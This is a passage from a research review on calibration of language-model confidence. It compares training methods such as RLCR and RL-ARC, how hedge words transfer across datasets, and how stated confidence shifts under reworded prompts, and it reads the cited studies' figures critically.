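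However, the starting ECE of 0.75 is partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues discarded many questions on which all ten samples agreed, to get a more even spread of labels. This cut accuracy on GSM8K from 46% in the full dataset to 23% in the test set. Before training, the model gave confidences of around 85–95% on almost every question, which produces a larger calibration error on a set where it is usually wrong.

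A similar method also improved discrimination in smaller models. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, sampled 100 answers per question and trained models to add one of five phrases to their answers, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". On new questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Llama 3.2 3B reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when they prompted the original model for its confidence. Ministral 8B reached 0.69, compared with 0.59. But the Llama model was less accurate after training, answering 53% of questions correctly, compared with 61% for the prompted model.

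Training can fail even on new questions from the same dataset. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a plan and a stopping rule, then trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on TriviaQA questions. Each confidence label was based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, ranging from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. On 1,000 held-out questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that should have ended the project under the stopping rule.

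Cacioli traces the failure to a filter in the plan. The filter kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low labels. Most of the remaining labels were 95%, so the model could fit them well by always stating 95%.

Training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained with the same labels assigned to random questions scored 0.501, so practice with the output format can't explain the gain. The improved model used only two confidence values. It stated 5% on 494 questions, where it was right 22% of the time, and 95% on 498, where it was right 77% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli chose this second analysis after the first one failed, so it needs replication, but the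 diagnosis fits Lin and colleagues' reversed experiment. In both cases, the model did badly where the labels had left out part of the confidence scale.

Faithfulness also carries over to similar questions. Eikema and colleagues used a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning to train OLMo2 13B, an open model, to add hedges that match how often its sampled answers agree. They trained it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as who directed a given film. The table gives the model's faithfulness score, cMFG, on PopQA and on two trivia datasets not used in training.

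| Version of OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained to hedge within the sentence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained to predict a number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Almost all of the improvement carried over to the other two datasets, even though the trained model's accuracy ranged from 22% on PopQA to 66% on TriviaQA. Eikema and colleagues describe these two datasets as "not strictly out-of-domain", which seems right, since all three consist of short factual questions. cMFG is also less sensitive than ECE to a change in difficulty. It averages over levels of internal confidence, so the share of questions on which the model is sure hardly affects it.

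These scores need some caution because a model that hedges every answer at 50% would get 0.75. The hedging model clearly varied its answers more than that, using all nine of its hedges on PopQA, from "impossible" on 34% of questions to "certain" on about 2%. The version that predicts a number scored highest, but about 98% of its predictions on PopQA lay between 0.1 and 0.7 and none exceeded 0.8, so its lead may partly reflect the safety of middling values. Both versions fell furthest behind the original model on questions where internal confidence was high and they understated it.

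The trained hedges could also confuse a reader. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. The hedge matched the model's samples, but naming an unlikely director is an odd way to answer the question.

### New topics

Steyvers and colleagues took the models they had trained on all three datasets and tested them on three new ones. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MetaMedQA covers medical cases and LegalBench covers legal reasoning. All the test questions were multiple choice, a format the models had been trained on with MMLU-Pro, so the main change was the topic. The arrows show results before and after training.

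| Test set | Model | Accuracy after training | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
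| LegalBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

Discrimination improved in every row, but usually by much less than on familiar topics. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average gain in AUROC was 0.05, compared with 0.17 on new questions from the training datasets. Calibration improved on medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA for both models.

The likely reason is that TruthfulQA is much easier than the training questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered only about 30% of the training questions correctly, after Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the easy ones. If its confidence had also averaged about 30% on the new topics, its ECE would have been about 0.48 on TruthfulQA, 0.38 on MetaMedQA and 0.32 on LegalBench. The actual ECEs were 0.18, 0.18 and 0.20, so the model did adjust to the easier questions, but not enough. GPT-3 also adjusted too little on the easier arithmetic questions.

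An additional experiment suggests why calibration can worsen while discrimination holds up. Steyvers and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1-mini on the share of samples that agreed, without converting it to an accuracy. AUROC on familiar topics barely changed, but ECE rose from between 0.04 and 0.08 to between 0.23 and 0.40. The conversion puts the numbers on the right scale, which depends on the dataset. On the full datasets, agreement among samples overstated accuracy badly for MMLU-Pro (an ECE of 0.29) and only slightly for TriviaQA (0.08). A model that has learned to gauge its own consistency might therefore still rank answers reasonably well on a new topic, but report its confidence on a scale learned from the old ones.

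Calibration can improve without any self-assessment. Ordinary chat models tend to be overconfident on most topics, so lowering their confidence usually helps. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* without training the models that answered the questions. They fitted a two-parameter correction to a model's confidence on one dataset, then had another model rewrite the answers with hedges to match the corrected confidence. The correction still reduced calibration error on a different dataset, by 12% to 62% on average across five models. Sometimes a correction from another dataset worked better than one from the same dataset. Yeh and colleagues explain that this can happen when both datasets have errors in the same direction and the errors are more consistent in the dataset used to fit the correction. So a lower ECE on a new topic is weak evidence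 that a model has learned to judge its own answers. A higher AUROC is better evidence, because a uniform correction can't produce it.

#### Transfer after reinforcement learning

RLCR, the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, has the same weakness on new topics. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or BigMath and tested it on several unfamiliar datasets, including ones on trivia, science and common sense. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the training in *RL-ARC* and added two more models. The table gives both papers' results for RLCR. For AUROC on new topics, the first figure is from the model before RLCR training.

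| Experiment | AUROC, familiar topic | AUROC, new topics | ECE, familiar topic | ECE, new topics | Brier score, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B on BigMath | 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA | 0.57 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
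| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B on BigMath | 0.58 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen3-8B on BigMath | 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Lee and Lee: Llama-8B on BigMath | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

In the first row, discrimination was almost as good on new topics as on familiar ones, and only calibration got worse. This is the most encouraging result for RLCR, but Lee and Lee's repeat experiment did not match it. With the same model and training dataset, they found a much lower AUROC on both familiar and new topics. The two papers used different sets of new topics, which could explain some of the gap on new topics, but not the gap on HotpotQA itself.

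Only the first row has a Brier score better than 0.25, which is what always stating 50% scores on any dataset. Training still helped, since the original models scored between 0.34 and 0.49 on new topics, but most of that improvement came from the models no longer being highly confident about everything. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new topics often remains high. Their model's confidences in competing answers to the same question also sometimes added up to more than 100%, mainly on unfamiliar datasets.

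Where RLCR did transfer, writing about uncertainty accounted for some of the improvement, but the reward accounted for more. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on HotpotQA to skip the written analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, its ECE on new topics rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to a model trained on correctness alone lowered that model's ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

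Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of supervised training on 500 example uncertainty analyses, written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, before reinforcement learning on mathematics. This improved ECE on new topics from 0.25 to 0.18 and AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy on those topics fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. They suggest that the extra training made the model forget some of what it knew.

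Separate classifiers generally transferred worse than the models' own statements. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. It had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, better than RLCR's 0.67, but only 0.55 on new topics. In Lee and Lee's experiment with Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of a similar external estimator dropped from 0.83 to 0.57. A classifier can evidently discriminate well on its training topic by using patterns that exist only in that topic.

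Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, tries to reduce overconfidence on new topics. The model states one confidence in its answer, c, and another in its reasoning, r. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty:

- for a correct answer, the penalty is λ₁(c − r)², which discourages a gap between the two confidences;
- for a wrong answer, it is λ₂r², which discourages confidence in the reasoning.

After training on mathematics, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.19 on new topics, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for RLCR. Its AUROC was no better than RLCR's for Qwen2.5-7B (0.54) or Llama-8B (0.64), and slightly better for Qwen3-8B (0.69 against 0.66).

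For Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee also tested each penalty alone. The penalty for wrong answers reduced ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty for correct answers left it almost unchanged at 0.21. AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 throughout. These results would fit if the method mainly makes the model less confident. The combined reward favours understating confidence. With both weights set to 1, the model earns the most reward by stating 40% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. Understatement helps on new topics where accuracy averages 47% and the model is overconfident, but it could do harm on an easy topic such as TruthfulQA, where trained models already tend to understate their confidence.

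### New answer formats

No experiment in this section changes the answer format while keeping the topic fixed. Steyvers and colleagues came closest by training versions of GPT-4.1-mini on one dataset each and testing them on the other two. Answers are letters in MMLU-Pro, numbers in GSM8K and a few words in TriviaQA, so each test changes both format and topic.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
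|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.75 → 0.16 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.41 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.08 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.41 → 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.20 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.38 |

ECE fell in every case, by more than it did on medicine or law. But Steyvers and colleagues had removed easy questions from all three of these datasets, so a general drop in confidence was bound to lower ECE. The larger improvement therefore doesn't mean that a new format is easier to handle than a new topic.

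Some of the transfer goes beyond that. The model trained on GSM8K got only 21% of its training questions right. If it had stated 21% confidence on every TriviaQA question, its ECE would have been about 0.30, but the actual figure was 0.10. The model had therefore raised its confidence on easier questions in a format it had not been trained on.

Discrimination varied more, with AUROC rising by about 0.05 on average, the same as for the new topics, but individual results ranging from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.04. Training on TriviaQA also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%. Training on a mix of all three datasets avoided such losses, so the variety of the training data seems to matter at least as much as how much the test differs from it.

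Cacioli's rescued Gemma model provides a less reliable test. After the model was trained on TriviaQA's short answers, its AUROC on multiple-choice questions from MMLU rose from 0.535 to 0.616. But its accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to explain by training on 2,000 trivia questions with confidence labels. The original and trained models wrote their answers in different formats, so different programs had to read them. Only 66 of the control model's 498 answers were readable. The gain in AUROC is hard to interpret until someone repeats the test with a single method of reading answers.

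All of these formats are short. Eikema and colleagues note that they have not tested their hedging method on dialogue or long answers, where one response may contain many claims that each need a different hedge.

### A different kind of judgement

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training a model to rate its confidence in a single answer helps it compare two questions. In the comparison task, the model received two questions, picked the one it was more confident of answering correctly, and then answered both. The training label marked the question on which the model's ten sampled answers agreed more. A model that can accurately rate its confidence at 80% for one answer and 40% for another should be able to do this easily by picking the question with the higher rating.

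Training GPT-4.1-mini to rate answers did not help it compare questions, and training it on comparisons did not improve its ratings. After learning to rate answers, it picked the question with more consistent answers slightly less often. Its score for these choices (0.5 is chance) fell by 0.02 across TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA and LegalBench, whereas training on comparisons raised it by 0.07. Training on comparisons left the ECE of the model's ratings unchanged on average and lowered their AUROC by 0.02, a change too small to distinguish from zero. ECE was unlikely to improve because the comparison task contains no numbers, but practice at ordering questions should have improved AUROC. Llama 3.1 70B showed broadly the same lack of transfer.

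If fine-tuning gave a model better access to a single estimate of its own certainty, the model should improve however it is asked for that estimate. Steyvers and colleagues conclude instead that the models learned rating and comparing as two separate routines.

A less drastic explanation is that the model has one estimate of its certainty but needs separate practice to express it in each form. Timing could also explain the difference, because the model rates its confidence after answering and can take the answer into account, but in the comparison task it has to choose before answering either question. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Even so, a developer who has trained a model to give good percentages can't assume that it will also be good at choosing which questions to pass on to a human.

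Training on both tasks together raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on the three new topics by a further 0.03 and lowered their ECE by a further 0.04, compared with training on ratings alone. Its comparisons also improved. The joint training set was presumably larger too, so the variety of tasks may not be the only reason for these gains. Llama's ratings improved by similar amounts, but its comparisons scored 0.66, compared with 0.69 after training on comparisons alone. Steyvers and colleagues did not test whether joint training helps with judgements it leaves out, such as when to abstain or when to revise an answer.

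## Released models compared across datasets

Each experiment on confidence-trained models covers a few models and a few datasets. Researchers have tested released chat models much more widely, prompting them for a hedge or a number and comparing the results across datasets. But these models had no special training to express uncertainty in the way the tests require.

These comparisons can test whether a hedge such as "probably" marks the same level of certainty in an answer about films as in an answer about chemistry, as most readers assume. If it doesn't, we can't tell why, because two datasets can differ in topic, difficulty and answer format all at once.

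A hedge can be stable even if it is more common in some datasets than in others. Someone who says "probably" when they are about 70% sure will say it less often in an easy exam than in a hard one, but it should mean about 70% in both.

### The internal confidence behind a hedge

The broadest test of this comes from Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, who studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They set aside how people read each hedge and asked only whether a model uses it consistently. Their central quantity, marker internal confidence, is the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses a particular hedge on a particular dataset. They calculated it as follows:

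1. Prompt the model for a short answer with at most one hedge per sentence.
2. Measure the internal confidence in each sentence as the share of 20 further samples that another model judges consistent with it, counting unclear cases as half.
3. Average this figure over all sentences with the same hedge, ignoring hedges that appear fewer than ten times. Sentences with no hedge form a category of their own.

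The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. SimpleQA contains short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4, and the HaluEval task is to decide whether a response contains a made-up claim.

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
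| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

When Qwen3-32B wrote "probably" in answers to PopQA's questions about films and books, an average of 66% of its other responses were consistent with the sentence. On SciQ's science questions, the figure was 96%. In a survey that Liu and Cohan cite, people put the word at about 70%, so they would read it about right on PopQA but greatly underestimate the model's confidence on SciQ. Even sentences with "possibly" on SciQ had much higher internal confidence than those with "probably" on PopQA.

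A reader who learned the model's average confidence in its "probably" sentences from PopQA and applied it to SciQ would be off by at least 0.30 on average. On new PopQA questions, the average error would be at most about 0.18, the standard deviation of that confidence on PopQA.

Part of this shift may come from the question format. SciQ offers four options, so repeated answers match more easily than on PopQA's open questions, where the model can name a different person each time. But format can't explain all of it, because TruthfulQA also had open questions in this test and "probably" still averaged 0.88.

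The prompt may also be partly responsible. Its instruction to "provide only your hedged answer" made no exception for answers the models were sure of, so a model that followed it had to hedge even an answer it would give every time. On an easy science question, for instance, Qwen3-32B wrote "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", with an internal confidence of 1.00. A model that hedged only when unsure might use hedges more consistently.

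The measurement adds some noise. The judge compares whole sentences, including the hedge, and a cautious sentence is hard to contradict, which could make weak hedges look more confident than they are. For example, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" had an internal confidence of 1.00, although "uncertain" averaged only 0.35 on that dataset. The automatic search for hedges also picked up "often" in a sentence about cold oceans, where it describes frequency rather than the model's confidence.

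Liu and Cohan scored each model's consistency in several ways. For the error within a dataset, they estimated the model's average internal confidence for each hedge from training questions, then measured how far that average was from its internal confidence on test questions in the same dataset. For the error across datasets, they used test questions from a different dataset. They also used a rank correlation to check whether hedges kept the same order from one dataset to another (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

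| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Rank correlation, all sentences | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
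| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Averaged over all 13 models, the error was about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. GPT-5's error more than doubled, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had low error, but its hedges were almost interchangeable. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the hedges' averages was only 8% of their mean. If every hedge marks a confidence of about 0.9 on every dataset, the averages transfer very well, but a reader learns little from which hedge the model picks.

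Qwen3-32B's low error across datasets is also compatible with the large shift in "probably", because PopQA and SciQ lie near opposite ends of the word's range. The word averaged between 0.87 and 0.96 on seven of the 11 datasets, and the average gap between two datasets was about 0.15, half the gap between PopQA and SciQ. The error scores also leave out datasets without separate training and test questions.

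Removing the sentences without a hedge lowers the rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Models tend to be more confident in what they state without a hedge than in what they hedge, and this difference alone can keep the correlation fairly high. If a model's three hedges were in random order on each dataset but unhedged sentences always ranked highest, the rank correlation of the four categories would still average 0.6.

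Eleven of the 13 models lost rank correlation in this way. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlation rose to 0.80, and the very small Qwen3-1.7B, whose correlation stayed at about 0.78, so model size doesn't explain which models keep a consistent order. Raising the minimum number of uses per hedge from ten to 100 barely changed the main scores, so rare hedges are not the main cause of the instability.

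Some hedges kept their order across datasets. For Qwen3-32B, "probably" marked higher internal confidence than "possibly" on all 11. Finer distinctions were less consistent. "Presumably" ranked above "probably" on SciQ but below it on PopQA, and "might" ranked above "probably" on SimpleQA. Hedged sentences didn't always have lower internal confidence than unhedged ones, either. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences averaged 0.74, compared with 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

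One possible explanation is that models use hedges relative to the task, just as "tall" means something different for a child and a basketball player. "Possibly" would then mark an answer that is uncertain by the standards of the dataset. This fits the finding that, for eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a hedge rose with accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.60 or more. But the same pattern would appear if models placed hedges at random, and the weak rank correlations suggest that many hedges are close to random, apart from a few clear contrasts.

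### The accuracy behind a hedge

Someone deciding whether to trust a hedged answer may care more about how often such answers are correct than about the model's internal confidence. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven chat models on seven datasets, including medical, legal and mathematical questions. They defined a hedge's value as the share of a model's answers using that hedge that are correct. If 80% of a model's "fairly certain" answers are right on one dataset, "fairly certain" has a value of 0.80 for that model and dataset.

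The values held up well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points, but the error rose to 17.7 points on other datasets. The increase was smallest for GPT-4o, from 8.6 to 11.8 points, and much larger for Mistral 7B, from 10.6 to 24.8. The ranking of hedges also changed from dataset to dataset, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

When Liu and colleagues asked the same models for a percentage, the average calibration error was 16.6 points. Hedges therefore did better than numbers on a familiar dataset and about as well on an unfamiliar one. However, the comparison favours hedges, because the researchers derived the hedges' values from thousands of answers they had already marked right or wrong, but did not correct the percentages in this way.

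A hedge's accuracy is harder to keep stable across datasets than the internal confidence behind it. Even if a model used "probably" at the same internal confidence everywhere, the accuracy of its "probably" answers would differ if it had more confident misconceptions about law than about general science. We can't tell from the 2025 results alone whether the models' use of hedges changed or their internal confidence became a worse guide to the truth. Liu and Cohan's results indicate that the use of hedges changes too, although the two studies had only one model in common, Llama 3.1 8B, and used mostly different datasets.

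Liu and colleagues also found that models rarely had a hedge for answers that were very likely wrong. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset included a hedge whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. The question formats make this almost inevitable, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a serious failure to express uncertainty. Three of the datasets required a yes or no, where guessing is right about half the time, and the rest listed a few options, so a model that guessed would usually score well above 10%.

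### Translating a model's hedges for people

A model's hedges can be useful even if they don't match human usage. Suppose a model says "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is about 0.9, whatever the topic. People would read too much doubt into the word, but a developer could measure the pattern once and have software replace "perhaps" with "almost certainly". Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to study how consistently a model hedges separately from how well its hedges match human usage.

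In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this translation on older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They first compiled human readings of 115 phrases from psychology studies, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a separate set of values to each model, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers were correct. Because some phrases were rare, they also pulled similarly worded phrases towards similar values.

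The table compares some of the human values with those fitted to GPT-4o's answers on SciQ.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o on SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

By these figures, an answer from GPT-4o with "I think" deserves more trust than one with "very likely", but the individual values look unreliable. A value of zero for "likely" would mean such answers were almost never right, which is hard to believe on a dataset of fairly easy science questions. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same value, 0.355. The training set had only 300 questions from each dataset, so some values may depend on a few answers.

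The overall effect on discrimination is better evidence. With the human values, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which is worse than chance. Answers that sounded surer to people were slightly less likely to be right. The fitted values raised AUROC to about 0.60 by ranking the phrases differently, not by moving them all up or down.

Duan and colleagues also applied values fitted to one model to the answers of another, and AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72, so models seem to hedge in some of the same ways. But this test used only SciQ, so we can't tell from it whether values fitted on one subject would work on another.

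Qwen3-32B's "probably" corresponds to an average confidence of 0.66 on PopQA and 0.96 on SciQ. If a developer had to choose one number for both datasets, the best compromise would be 0.81, which is 0.15 away from each average. Adding more data from the same two datasets wouldn't reduce this error, because the word marks a different level of confidence in each. Separate translations for each subject would work better, but the developer would need to recognise the subject of every question and would have no translation for a new subject.

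If only the overall level changes on a new subject and the hedges keep their order, a small sample of checked answers from that subject might be enough to reset the scale. If the order also changes, the developer has to estimate every hedge again. If a model uses all its hedges at about the same level of confidence, as Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly did, even a perfect translation into numbers would give them all roughly the same value.

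### Stated numbers on long answers

Numbers don't need translating, since 80% has a fixed meaning, but a model can still use them inconsistently. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that require long written reasoning. The researchers collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven datasets, from simple arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA. After writing each response, the model gave the probability that its answer was correct.

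Most models gave only a few different confidence numbers, mainly high ones. In chat models without special training in long reasoning, Müller and colleagues found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy. Some reasoning models did a little better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on GPQA and on SciBench, a set of university-level calculation problems.

"No correlation" may be too strong a conclusion. The researchers grouped answers into bins by stated confidence and correlated the bins' confidence with their accuracy, counting every bin equally. When a model states the same few confidence levels for nearly all its answers, the other bins contain few answers, so their measured accuracy can be far off by chance. Even so, confidence levels that hardly vary are of little use to someone deciding which answers to trust.

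P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, failed in a similar way. Many of the models gave values close to 1 whether or not the answer was right, unlike the pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. The two studies differ in many ways besides training, so training may not explain the contrast. However, Müller and colleagues also found that chat training often pushed the probabilities of answer letters towards 0 or 1.

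Agreement among samples worked much better. The researchers generated ten responses per prompt and measured how often the responses gave the same final answer. This measure was well calibrated across model families and datasets, including the hardest datasets, so the models' behaviour indicated how reliable an answer was even when their stated confidence didn't. However, it requires ten responses instead of one, and it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats.

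The pattern also limits what developers can repair after the fact. They can rescale confidence scores that are too high but in the right order. If a model attaches 95% confidence to every answer, however, no formula applied to that number alone can identify which answers were better. Müller and colleagues make this point about token probabilities, and it applies equally to stated confidence.

### Answers with and without web search

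Many chatbots can now search the web before answering. When they do, their confidence should depend on whether they found the right page and read it correctly, as well as on what they already know. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) compared models' answers with and without access to search. Each model answered 783 factual questions both ways and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. The questions were about events before the models' training data ended, so the models could in principle answer without searching.

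The arrows show the change when search was available.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 |

Without search, ordinary chat models were fairly well calibrated. With search, accuracy rose for all four, but calibration got worse. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident.

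The figures don't support that explanation. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone could give GPT-5, with its accuracy of 90.7%, an ECE of at most 0.093, but the table gives 0.17. The Brier scores are even harder to explain by overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have scored 0.13 by stating 100% every time, far better than the reported 0.41. A model this accurate could score that badly only by giving low confidence to many correct answers.

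Other results in the paper also conflict with the table. Kale's count of how answers changed with search includes 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% on 783 questions means it got only about 192 wrong. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the paper is weak evidence that search harms calibration, and it can't establish whether models with search are too confident or not confident enough.

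### Humanity's Last Exam

Simple factual questions are also an easy test for the strongest current models. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a harder test, with 2,500 expert-level questions in many fields. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale Labs' leaderboard ranks models by accuracy but also reports a calibration error based on their stated confidence. This error is like ECE, but it squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

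Early results were very poor. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%, according to besthub.dev's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*. A model can have an error that large only if it gets most questions wrong while stating high confidence. The figure comes from a 2024 model answering questions far beyond its ability and doesn't show how well current models are calibrated.

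A newer model can have a lower calibration error just because it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every HLE question and gets 5% of them right, so its calibration error is 85 percentage points. If its successor also states 90% every time but gets 70% right, the error falls to 20 points, although neither model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Mistakes in the answer key also complicate the comparison because they can cause confident, correct answers to be marked wrong, and this problem grows as accuracy rises. A better test of progress is whether the newer model states lower confidence on the questions it still gets wrong than on those it gets right.

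## Experiments that change wording, tone, persona or add an attack

A model's confidence should change with the difficulty of the questions, but comparisons across datasets don't show how much of the change is justified. Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the question fixed and changing only how they present it. For example, adding a typo or a compliment to a question about who directed a film provides no evidence about the director, so the model's confidence in a given answer should barely change.

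The experiments below used ordinary chat models or pretrained models that had not been trained to express uncertainty. The closest result for a confidence-trained model comes from Damani and colleagues, whose RLCR model's ECE rose when they told it to skip its written uncertainty analysis. This was a harsher change than rewording a prompt, because it removed a step the model had practised in training.

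### Rewording the request

Most prompts ask for an answer and a confidence together. Xia and colleagues had a model answer a question first, then used a second prompt to ask how likely the answer was to be correct, so that they could reword each prompt separately. They tried ten wordings of the first prompt and seven of the second. The seven covered three numerical scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10), the words "confidence" and "certainty" in place of "probability", and a choice among 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", presented either as a list or as lettered options.

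The robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's stated confidence across the versions of a prompt, averaged over questions. Rewording the instruction to answer gave a score of 0.986, or a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Rewording the request for confidence gave 0.913, or 8.7 points. If a developer showed users only the answers above 80% confidence, a spread of 8.7 points would mean that the wording of the request decided whether some answers appeared.

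Part of that spread comes from turning phrases into numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 95%, so a model that gives 100% on every numerical scale and then picks the strongest phrase seems to vary by about two points even though its confidence hasn't changed. Most of the spread must have other causes. The models' confidences agreed better across scales and synonyms than between numbers and phrases, and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent than larger ones.

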